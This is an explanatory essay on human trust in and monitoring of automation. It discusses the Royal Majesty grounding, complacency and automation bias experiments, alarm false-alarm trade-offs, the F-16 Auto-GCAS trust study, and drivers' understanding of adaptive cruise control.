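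The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. He told the master that he had seen the next buoy in the lanes, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

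Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, points out that a chart would have shown no shallow water where the second officer thought the ship was. Switching the radar from a 6-mile to a 12-mile range would have shown him Nantucket. At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and five minutes later it ran aground.

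Both officers used the map to decide what the evidence meant, but the second officer's error was more serious. The chief officer saw a buoy that fitted the map and failed to confirm which one it was. The second officer made several observations that did not fit the map, but he dismissed them and kept trusting it.

### What years of good positions had taught

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This is an inference, but their testimony supports it, since they considered GPS better than the other instruments on board. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

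The crew had also learned what GPS trouble looked like. Interference or an obstructed antenna had sometimes made the positions unreliable for a few minutes, which the officers called "chopping". The map jumped, and the position alarm usually sounded. After several of these episodes, an officer could reasonably conclude that he would notice if GPS went wrong. The letters DR and SOL had also appeared each time, so the officers may have learned to disregard them.

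The engineers Wiener and Curry had described this danger in 1980 as "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to rely on a backup warning and stop checking the primary indication. In 1987, a jet crashed in Detroit, killing all but one of the 155 people on board. Its crew had failed to confirm the position of the wing flaps and slats before take-off. They had apparently relied on a warning system to alert them, but it was not working.

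Personal experience cannot fully explain the weak monitoring on the Royal Majesty. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May, less than six weeks before the grounding. He had trained for three weeks with the navigator and the chief officer, mostly in routine conditions, and he did not routinely check GPS against Loran-C. He may have adopted his colleagues' trust in the system along with their routines, without the years of evidence that theirs was based on.

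The officers' trust had low temporal specificity. It matched the receiver's performance over several years but did not fall when the receiver lost its signal. Their mental model was also incomplete, since they probably did not know that the position alarm could miss this kind of fault. But a crew with no experience of GPS might also have overlooked two small abbreviations displayed in another room. We cannot tell from one accident how much of the inattention came from past reliability and how much from poor design.

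### Complacency in the laboratory

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the effect of reliability in a flight simulation. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

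For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gives the levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, which means the routine caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions and left the other 2 or 7 for the participant.

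After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants using automation with variable reliability. Whether the constant level was high or low made little difference. In a second experiment, participants had only the monitoring to do. They detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

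In the second experiment, participants could see the failures well enough when they had nothing else to do. With three tasks, they apparently gave less attention to the automated one. This may explain the weak result of an earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in which participants watched simulated air traffic with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. They reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that the session was too short, and a single task too easy, to produce complacency.

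Later experiments ruled out display position and inexperience as explanations for the poor monitoring. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, and participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly. Likewise, the ship's officers read coordinates every hour from a screen that also displayed DR and SOL. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found a similar effect in experienced pilots.

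A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than the ship's GPS had been. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to the ship's conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Participants were less likely to detect the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. But half an hour without a failure is still much shorter than the ship's three years, and no participant was responsible for a ship.

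### Who becomes complacent

If complacency were a personality trait, employers could select people who lacked it, perhaps with the questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used. One of its 20 items asks whether cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers (MITRE, 2021). Such items measure general attitudes to automation rather than how carefully somebody monitors a particular system.

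Under constant reliability, high scorers detected far more failures than low scorers, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Yet *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993) reports that among the high scorers, those with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.42. The study had 24 participants. If half of them were high scorers, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and the comparison of high and low scorers under constant reliability would rest on even smaller groups. The results are too weak to justify using the questionnaire to select staff, or to show that trusting people are better monitors.

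Self-confidence may matter more. In Prinzel's experiment, people's confidence in their ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency. But confident people also relied less on strategies for managing their workload, which could cause problems in a busy cockpit.

### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how people monitor a system. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka studied a related problem they called automation bias, in which people use an automated aid's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

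Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect aid. When the aid failed to prompt them, people who had it missed more events than people who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

Both errors occurred on the Royal Majesty. No loud alarm sounded when the satellite signal was lost, so the officers did not notice, which was an error of omission. The second officer made an error of commission when he relied on the GPS, which had the ship on track, and reported a buoy he had not seen. More frequent monitoring would have helped with the first error but might not have helped with the second, because he already had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight.

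### When is it reasonable not to check?

Moray, who had worked on the milk plant experiments, objected to how researchers were using the idea of complacency. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, and a system that rarely fails deserves only an occasional look, so even someone who divides attention optimally will miss some failures. To prove that an operator is complacent, researchers have to show that she checked less often than she should have. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

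Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that humans cannot sustain perfect attention, which is a further reason to reject constant watching as the standard. It is more useful to ask how often to check, which can be worked out with a simple model.

Suppose a comparison of GPS with Loran-C costs an amount c, mostly in the officer's time. Silent GPS failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs d on average. An officer who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so failures cost λdT/2 per hour. The sum of these two costs is lowest when

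T = √(2c / λd)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a check costs $10 and GPS fails silently once in 10,000 hours. In mid-ocean there is nothing to hit, so an unnoticed failure might cost only $100 an hour in extra sailing. The best interval between checks would then be about 45 hours, longer than the 41-hour voyage. If a failure near the shoals costs $100,000 an hour, the best interval there drops to about 85 minutes.

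These figures support Moray's main point. An officer who checked at the ideal interval near the shoals would still take 42 minutes on average to notice a failure. If the ship ran aground in that time, he would have been unlucky rather than complacent. Under the formula, greater reliability also justifies fewer checks, but not proportionally fewer. If GPS became a hundred times more reliable, he should check a tenth as often.

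The officers could not have known the failure rate precisely. If silent failures occurred on 1% of crossings, the ship would still have about a 5% chance of making 300 crossings without one. At that rate, which is one failure in 4,100 hours, the best interval between checks near the shoals would be 54 minutes. Hundreds of good voyages are therefore a good reason to check less often in mid-ocean, but not to stop checking near land.

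The model assumes that each check can reveal a failure, but the hourly plots could not. The officers made about 33 of them between losing the signal and running aground, more than the model recommends for most of the voyage. Checking more often would not have helped if they had kept comparing GPS with itself instead of with an independent source.

Moray's argument does not excuse the second officer after the lookouts reported the red lights. Suppose he had thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that GPS was wrong, and that such lights were a thousand times more likely to appear if the ship was off course than if it was in the lanes. The reports should have raised his estimate to about 1 in 11. With a ship at stake, a risk that large would clearly have justified walking to the chart room.

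Another problem is that an officer who skips a check saves his own time, while passengers and the shipping company share any loss from a failure. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models how people with limited attention prepare for unlikely situations. It finds that people are unprepared for a rare event when, among other conditions, the right action is unrelated to what they normally do. The model also distinguishes the attention people choose to give from the amount that would be efficient overall. A crew's checking habits could likewise suit the crew without being best for the passengers and the company.

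### Evidence that would separate the two

Counting missed failures is not enough to show whether someone is complacent. Researchers also need to record how often people look at the automated system, and to know the failure rate and the stakes well enough to calculate how often people should look. If researchers then raised the failure rate or the stakes, a person with a reasonable monitoring policy would look more often, whereas a complacent person would carry on as before.

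The 1993 experiment offers a partial test of optimal monitoring. The automation missed seven malfunctions in the low-reliability group for every two in the high-reliability group. By the formula above, other things being equal, participants in the low-reliability group should have looked almost twice as often. Yet they detected failures no better, which suggests that they had not increased their monitoring enough. This counts against optimal monitoring, but the groups were small and detection is only an indirect measure of looking. The better detection under variable reliability fits either view, since people have good reason to look more often at an unpredictable machine.

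Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to Moray's standard. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis they looked up. Participants checked too little, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Comparing what people checked with what the task required gives better evidence of complacency than missed failures alone. The study doesn't settle whether full verification was worth the effort, since participants in a simulation lose little by accepting a wrong diagnosis.

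### Returning the task to the operator

Bahner and colleagues also found that people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Another way to interrupt a long run of success is to give the task back to the operator for a while. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. Its supporters hope to keep the benefits of automation without losing the operator's awareness of the system.

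Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the idea with the same three flight tasks. Participants monitored an automated engine display for three 30-minute sessions, and all groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The comparison groups never did. After the task returned to automatic control, both groups that had taken it over detected more failures than before.

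The improvement could have come from renewed familiarity with the engine display or from the interruption itself. The experiment does not show how long the benefit would last over months of routine work. Manual control takes effort, and on a ship or aircraft the operator may have more pressing tasks.

The Royal Majesty's officers already did a manual task every hour, plotting the ship's position by hand, but they copied the position from the GPS receiver. The task would have kept them familiar with the alternatives to GPS only if it had included taking positions from Loran-C, landmarks or depth soundings. The NTSB recommended that the cruise line require its officers to use more than one source of position, and that future navigation systems automatically compare positions from independent receivers and warn the crew when the positions differ.

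## Alarms and automatic collision avoidance: false alarms, misses and rescues

A designer of the warning the NTSB recommended must choose how far apart the two receivers' positions can be before the alarm sounds. If it sounds at 50 metres, ordinary receiver errors will set it off many times on a voyage. If it sounds at 5 kilometres, it will rarely disturb anyone, but a ship may drift a long way before the crew hears it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, in which the danger is real but the alarm stays silent, at the expense of more false alarms, and only a better detector can reduce both.

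### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

Suppose a system checks 100,000 encounters between aircraft, of which 100 are dangerous. It detects 99% of the dangerous encounters and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the safe ones. An air traffic controller will hear 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of the alarms will be false. This happens even with a very good detector because safe encounters are so much more common than dangerous ones.

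The designer could raise the alarm threshold. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this choice, a detector reduces the evidence to a single number and sounds the alarm when that number passes the threshold. If the numbers for safe and dangerous encounters follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the detection rate falls to 90% cuts the false alarms from 999 to about 37. Most alarms are then true, but the system misses ten dangerous encounters instead of one.

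The better threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,000. A sensible alarm for a catastrophe will therefore be wrong most of the time. But this reasoning assumes people respond equally well to every alarm, however many false ones they have heard. If 999 false alarms lead controllers to ignore one alarm in ten, they will act on only 89 of the dangerous encounters, compared with the 90 they could have acted on with the higher threshold.

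Alarms in real use are often wrong. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system in upper airspace over West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and that expert reviewers judged 313 of them false.

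### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

In 2001 the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, describes compliance as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. "Reliance" usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

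How readily a person acts on an alarm (compliance) should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and how far she relies on silence (reliance) should depend on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key if the reading left a safe range that changed on every trial. After practice there were 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the reading left the range in half of them.

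One group had no aid, and three others had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. For the first of these three, the aid was always right. For the second, it caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. For the third, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and participants knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

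| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Safe silences | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Seconds to respond on trials with a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses did not weaken compliance, since participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms made people about four times slower to respond to true alarms, evidently because they checked the gauge first. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid also detected failures less accurately than people with no aid.

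False alarms also made participants rely less on the aid's silence, which the simple theory does not predict. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the joystick worse than those with the perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded. They seem to have watched the gauge while the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so lower trust in the aid as a whole. A person who checks the gauge recognises a false alarm at once, but may not learn of a miss until the trial ends.

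Dixon and colleagues also suggest that participants looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, an explanation that deserves more weight than they give it. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm on 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so participants could be almost sure they would soon have one to judge. Looking early would then be good planning rather than distrust of the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues reply that these participants were still slow to decide, but that shows only that preparing did not help them much.

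Other experiments disagree about whether false alarms also interfere with other tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the gauges and away from other tasks. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that more false alerts lowered compliance while performance on the other task improved. Meyer's distinction predicts this result if a lower alert threshold lets people worry less about misses.

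### Controllers whose alerts are often false

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to an alarm because it is so often false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed course, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

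Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

Watching traffic is a controller's main job, whereas Dixon's students had to look away from one task to check an alarm about another. A controller who has already seen two aircraft converging does not need to trust the alert, so its record of false alarms hardly matters. The controller study is therefore good evidence that false alerts need not make air traffic less safe, but weaker evidence about trust. Trust matters most when the controller has not noticed a conflict, and such cases may have been too few to reveal a difference between the five facilities.

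### When one aid's errors lower trust in another

A cockpit or control room usually has many alarms, and some are better than others. In the milk plant, operators who lost trust in one controller went on trusting the rest. But in Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, distrust did spread. Their 36 participants watched two gauges, each with its own aid, while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Participants tended to treat the two aids as one system, so the less reliable aid lowered their trust in the more reliable one.

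A person who judges two automated aids by their combined record will check the more reliable one too often and the less reliable one too seldom. Judging them together is reasonable at first, because similar aids may share a fault. It becomes a mistake once she has seen enough of each to tell how their reliability differs, but someone operating a joystick may not have the attention to track each aid separately.

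Experienced pilots may be better at keeping one system's errors from lowering their trust in others. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues. Thirteen fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator supervised four drones in each scenario and chose one for a strike. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly, and giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no difference.

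The pilots' expertise is one possible reason. Another is their task, which was to watch each drone for errors and so required them to judge the drones separately. With only thirteen pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, and Lyons says that others need to replicate it.

### A system that takes control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness from the forces of a hard turn. The Air Force had tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the warnings were not enough because they were prone to false alarms, a conscious pilot might misunderstand them or pull up incorrectly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

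The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to respond for the system to work, but she can switch it off, so her trust matters before the emergency, when she decides whether to leave it on.

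A false alarm from an automatic collision avoidance system is worse than an unwanted noise because the system abruptly pulls the aircraft away from whatever the pilot was doing. The designers of Auto-GCAS therefore ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision came last because pilots might turn off a system that got in their way, and it would then prevent no crashes. Auto-GCAS was meant to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash seen in the past. If pilots left it on for only half of their flying, it would prevent about 49%, fewer than a system that was 60% effective and always on.

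To find a threshold pilots would accept, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights the designers worked out when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The system must begin its recovery within this time, which might be 1.5 seconds.

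Waiting this long makes the choice between false alarms and misses easier. An alert pilot who knows where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up already, so an aircraft that is still descending is probably in trouble. A system that warned earlier would have to distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is diving on purpose. But waiting also leaves less margin for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's estimate of its position.

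Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training. The head-up display shows two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, that move together as a recovery approaches, and the pilots said these helped them anticipate what the system would do.

### How trust changed in the squadrons

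Test pilots had seen the system work many times, but most F-16 pilots had not. The system had been in development since at least 1983 and had "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). From 2015 to 2018, researchers tracked opinion of it in the squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first year of interviews, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarised all three years.

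| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system. Early errors had made them uncertain, and technical explanations of what had gone wrong helped. Some units flew with the system off. By the second year, pilots knew more and had begun to find it predictable. More of them also knew what the recovery manoeuvre felt like, because instructors were having them use a related function in training that lets pilots trigger it themselves.

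Nuisance activations continued as trust rose. A new kind worried pilots in the second year, and engineers were still preparing a fix in the third. By then, Lyons reports, pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. This resembles the result from the milk plant, where operators tolerated a constant fault better than an erratic one.

The study cannot show how much each change contributed to the rise in trust, because engineers were improving the system, training changed, and pilots gained experience during the same three years. The number of participants also fell each year, and if pilots who disliked the system were less willing to take part, the rise would look larger than it was.

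### Learning from other pilots' rescues

Even in the third year, only about a third of the pilots had experienced an activation, yet almost all of them trusted the system. Much of that trust must have come from something other than their own emergencies. Lyons attributes a large part of it to stories of pilots whom the system had saved.

The first rescue came early in the study. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* recounts that the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving an F-16 over Syria. The most influential rescue was in May 2016, when a foreign trainee flying with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness under high acceleration. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes his later visit to the people who had tested the system. The Air Force released the cockpit video, in which his instructor shouts at him to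 recover as the aircraft dives. Lyons calls the video the tipping point of the study's second year, and by the third it had become "kind of legendary". By September 2016 the system had saved four lives, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

A later count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reported by Defence Blog, is ten pilots and nine aircraft saved since late 2014. Rescues are so rare that almost no pilot experiences one. Suppose a force of 1,000 pilots has two rescues a year. Over a 20-year career, a pilot has about a 4% chance of being rescued but may hear of 40 rescues. When a system acts only in rare emergencies, nearly all the evidence a user has about whether it works in them comes from other people's experience.

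A pilot's own flights show her mostly the collision avoidance system's false alarms, because she feels every unnecessary pull-up, while her colleagues' stories are mostly about rescues. She learns little about misses from either, since a pilot whom the system fails to save may not be alive to describe it. Unless accident investigators made the failures equally well known, her squadron would hear much the same stories about a system with ten rescues and no failures as about one with ten rescues and ten failures.

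Trust learned from colleagues can therefore be too high, too low or about right, depending on which stories people hear. The second officer of the Royal Majesty may have picked up too much trust in GPS from his shipmates. F-16 pilots probably began with too little trust in Auto-GCAS, and the stories they heard raised it closer to the level the system's test results justified.

The same stories could also lead pilots to trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save her may fly more aggressively, and may use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground she can go. Surveys of trust would not reveal this, because a pilot who trusts the system as a last resort and one who relies on it to fly lower could give the same answers. Researchers could detect it by using flight recordings to compare how close pilots came to the ground before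 and after they had the system.

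## Partly automated cars: how drivers' mental models form and fail

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds in an emergency and leaves the rest to the pilot. In partly automated cars, by contrast, the system does the routine driving, and drivers have to step in when it can't handle a situation. They therefore need a good idea of where it will fail, which they get from what other people tell them beforehand and from their own experience on the road.

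### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen. If it detects a slower vehicle ahead, it slows down and follows at a set distance. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, calls the combination partial automation. As IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) explains, these systems cannot handle many common situations, so the driver must pay close attention and be ready to take over at any time.

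Tesla's version, Autopilot, uses cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to find the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Faded markings, low sun, poor visibility or an obstructed camera can cause errors. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) adds that the car's separate collision warning and automatic braking mainly recognise vehicles and may not react to a barrier.

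A car can have these limits even when every part is working. It may steer towards a barrier because its designers never built it to recognise one. The driver can't easily predict this, since a faded line that she sees easily may be too faint for the camera. If nobody has told her about the limit, she may learn of it only when the car makes a mistake.

### Describing the limits in advance

In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems tested how much the initial description of a system matters. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, using identical adaptive cruise control. Before starting, each person read one of three descriptions of the system. One was correct, one left out the problems the system would have, and one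 included extra problems that never occurred.

Trust rose steadily among people who had read the correct description, even though they met the system's limits on the road. It fell steadily and did not recover among those who had read nothing about these limits. People who had read about the extra problems began with less trust than the correctly informed group, but their trust rose in the same way.

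So the same failures reduced trust less when people expected them, which is consistent with Riley's finding about known faults. A driver who was warned about a failure learns little new about the system when it happens, whereas a driver who wasn't warned learns that her picture of the system was wrong and may reasonably wonder what else the description left out.

The experiment also measured alertness by recording how often participants completed a visual task on a screen throughout each drive. A driver who expects trouble should leave the task alone for a while and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers did this before the system reached its limits, while those given the incomplete description did it only after they had learned from the first failure where to be careful.

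By the end, the other two groups' mental models were close to that of the correctly informed group. Experience therefore made up for a bad description, but people who had to learn from surprises lost trust along the way. Each group had only 17 people, and the failures were simulated, whereas on a real road the first unannounced failure may cause a crash.

### Limits that drivers forget

Participants tended to drop the extra problems from their mental models if they never encountered them. By the second drive, they were already less alert in the situations their description had warned about. This forgetting was harmless and made their mental models more accurate, because the system did not have those problems, but forgetting real limits in the same way would be dangerous.

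In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive a car equipped with it ten times on the same route over two months. Limits that the manual described but the drivers did not encounter tended to drop out of their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of such limits.

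A driver who has not encountered a system limit has a little evidence that the warning was exaggerated. But if the manual warns of a problem that occurs once in 2,000 km on average, a driver has an 83% chance of not encountering it in the ten drives, which totaled about 370 km, even if the warning is true. If she was 95% sure of the warning at the start, she should still be 94% sure at the end, so forgetting it is a much larger change than her experience justifies.

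Trust in the road experiment followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, in which each repetition adds less than the one before. Suppose a driver's trust is 20 points below its eventual level after her first session, and the gap after each later session is 20 points divided by the number of sessions so far. The gap will be 10 points after the second session, 4 after the fifth and 2 after the tenth. More than half of the change between the first session and the tenth happens by the second.

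In the experiment, trust levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth session (about 185 km, or three and a half hours of driving) and did not fall afterwards. This suggests that drivers should get most of their instruction at the very beginning, when their opinions are still forming.

However, stable trust is not necessarily well informed. The drivers took the same route every time, so their trust may have levelled off because they had stopped encountering new situations. Walker and colleagues argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not only by time or distance. A driver who has only seen a car hold its lane through wide motorway bends is still inexperienced, even after a hundred of them.

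This is a better measure in principle but hard to apply. Walker and colleagues themselves ask what counts as a separate situation. A driver would treat the same bend at nine in the morning and at noon as one situation, but it may be two for a camera that faces the sun at nine. Drivers probably group situations by what affects human vision, so they may think they have tested the car in conditions it has not yet driven in.

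### Requests to take over and malfunctions

Some cars go beyond partial automation by letting the driver do something else on certain roads. They prompt her to take over when they reach the limits of what they can handle. Two experiments in a German driving simulator tracked trust in such a car from minute to minute. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. After each overtaking manoeuvre, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

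In the first experiment, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the 31 participants. Among the others, trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 during the automated drive. A request to take over lowered trust slightly in both groups, but it soon recovered. In the malfunction group, the car then gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Trust dropped by about 0.6 points but returned to its previous level after one successful manoeuvre.

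The second experiment, with 47 people, left out the requests to take over and tested the effect of advance information. Half the participants learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong.

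| Group | Before | Straight after | One manoeuvre later | Last manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, full information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, little information | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
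| Second experiment, no malfunction, full information | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

The groups without a malfunction gave their ratings at the same points in the drive. Two of these groups also gave slightly lower ratings at the second of the four points, where the questionnaire was longer, so the longer questionnaire may have caused a small part of the drop after the malfunction.

The malfunction lowered trust by 0.08 points among participants given full information and by 0.47 points among those without it. The direction agrees with Beggiato and Krems's result, but the evidence is weak. The two groups had only 12 and 11 members, and the researchers tested for a dip and recovery within each group but did not directly compare the two dips. The information did not noticeably lower trust before the drive, which should reassure manufacturers who fear it would put customers off.

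The participants in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but nobody had explained its cause, and their trust still fell when it happened again. This suggests that the explanation helped more than the practice. However, this comparison is between two separate experiments, and neither included a group that received only the explanation.

Trust recovered faster here than in the milk plant, where it took several trials to recover from a single fault. The malfunction was mild, since the car stopped itself safely, and the simulation put participants back in the automated car afterwards. A driver on a real motorway might have switched the system off and learned nothing more about it.

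A second request to take over, near the end of the first experiment, had a more lasting effect. Among people who had not experienced a malfunction, trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and was 5.0 after the car resumed driving. Among those who had, it fell from 6.0 to 5.8 and then to 5.5. Perhaps people forgive one interruption but start to doubt a car that keeps asking them to take over. Trust was measured only once after the car resumed driving, so the decline could also have been temporary.

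### What owners learn in six months

Owners choose their own routes and get far more varied experience than participants in a simulator. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They took a test of their understanding of the system at the start, four times over the next 16 weeks, and again after six months.

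On average, the drivers' understanding improved, mostly because they learned more about the system's limits. Six months of ordinary driving exposes people to more of a system's limits than ten trips along one route, which may explain why this result differs from the finding that drivers forget limits. The test itself may also have helped, because its six rounds of questions about limits were much like the reminders that Beggiato and colleagues recommend.

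Drivers also varied widely around this average. Those who knew a good deal at the start learned more, while those who knew little did not improve, and some of them knew less after six months. A few of these drivers were also highly confident in what they knew. The loop between trust and use may explain part of this. A driver who knows that the system can miss a stationary car will notice when it nearly does, but one who doesn't may attribute the late braking to traffic and not change her opinion of the system. If she is also confident in what she knows, she will see no reason to read the manual.

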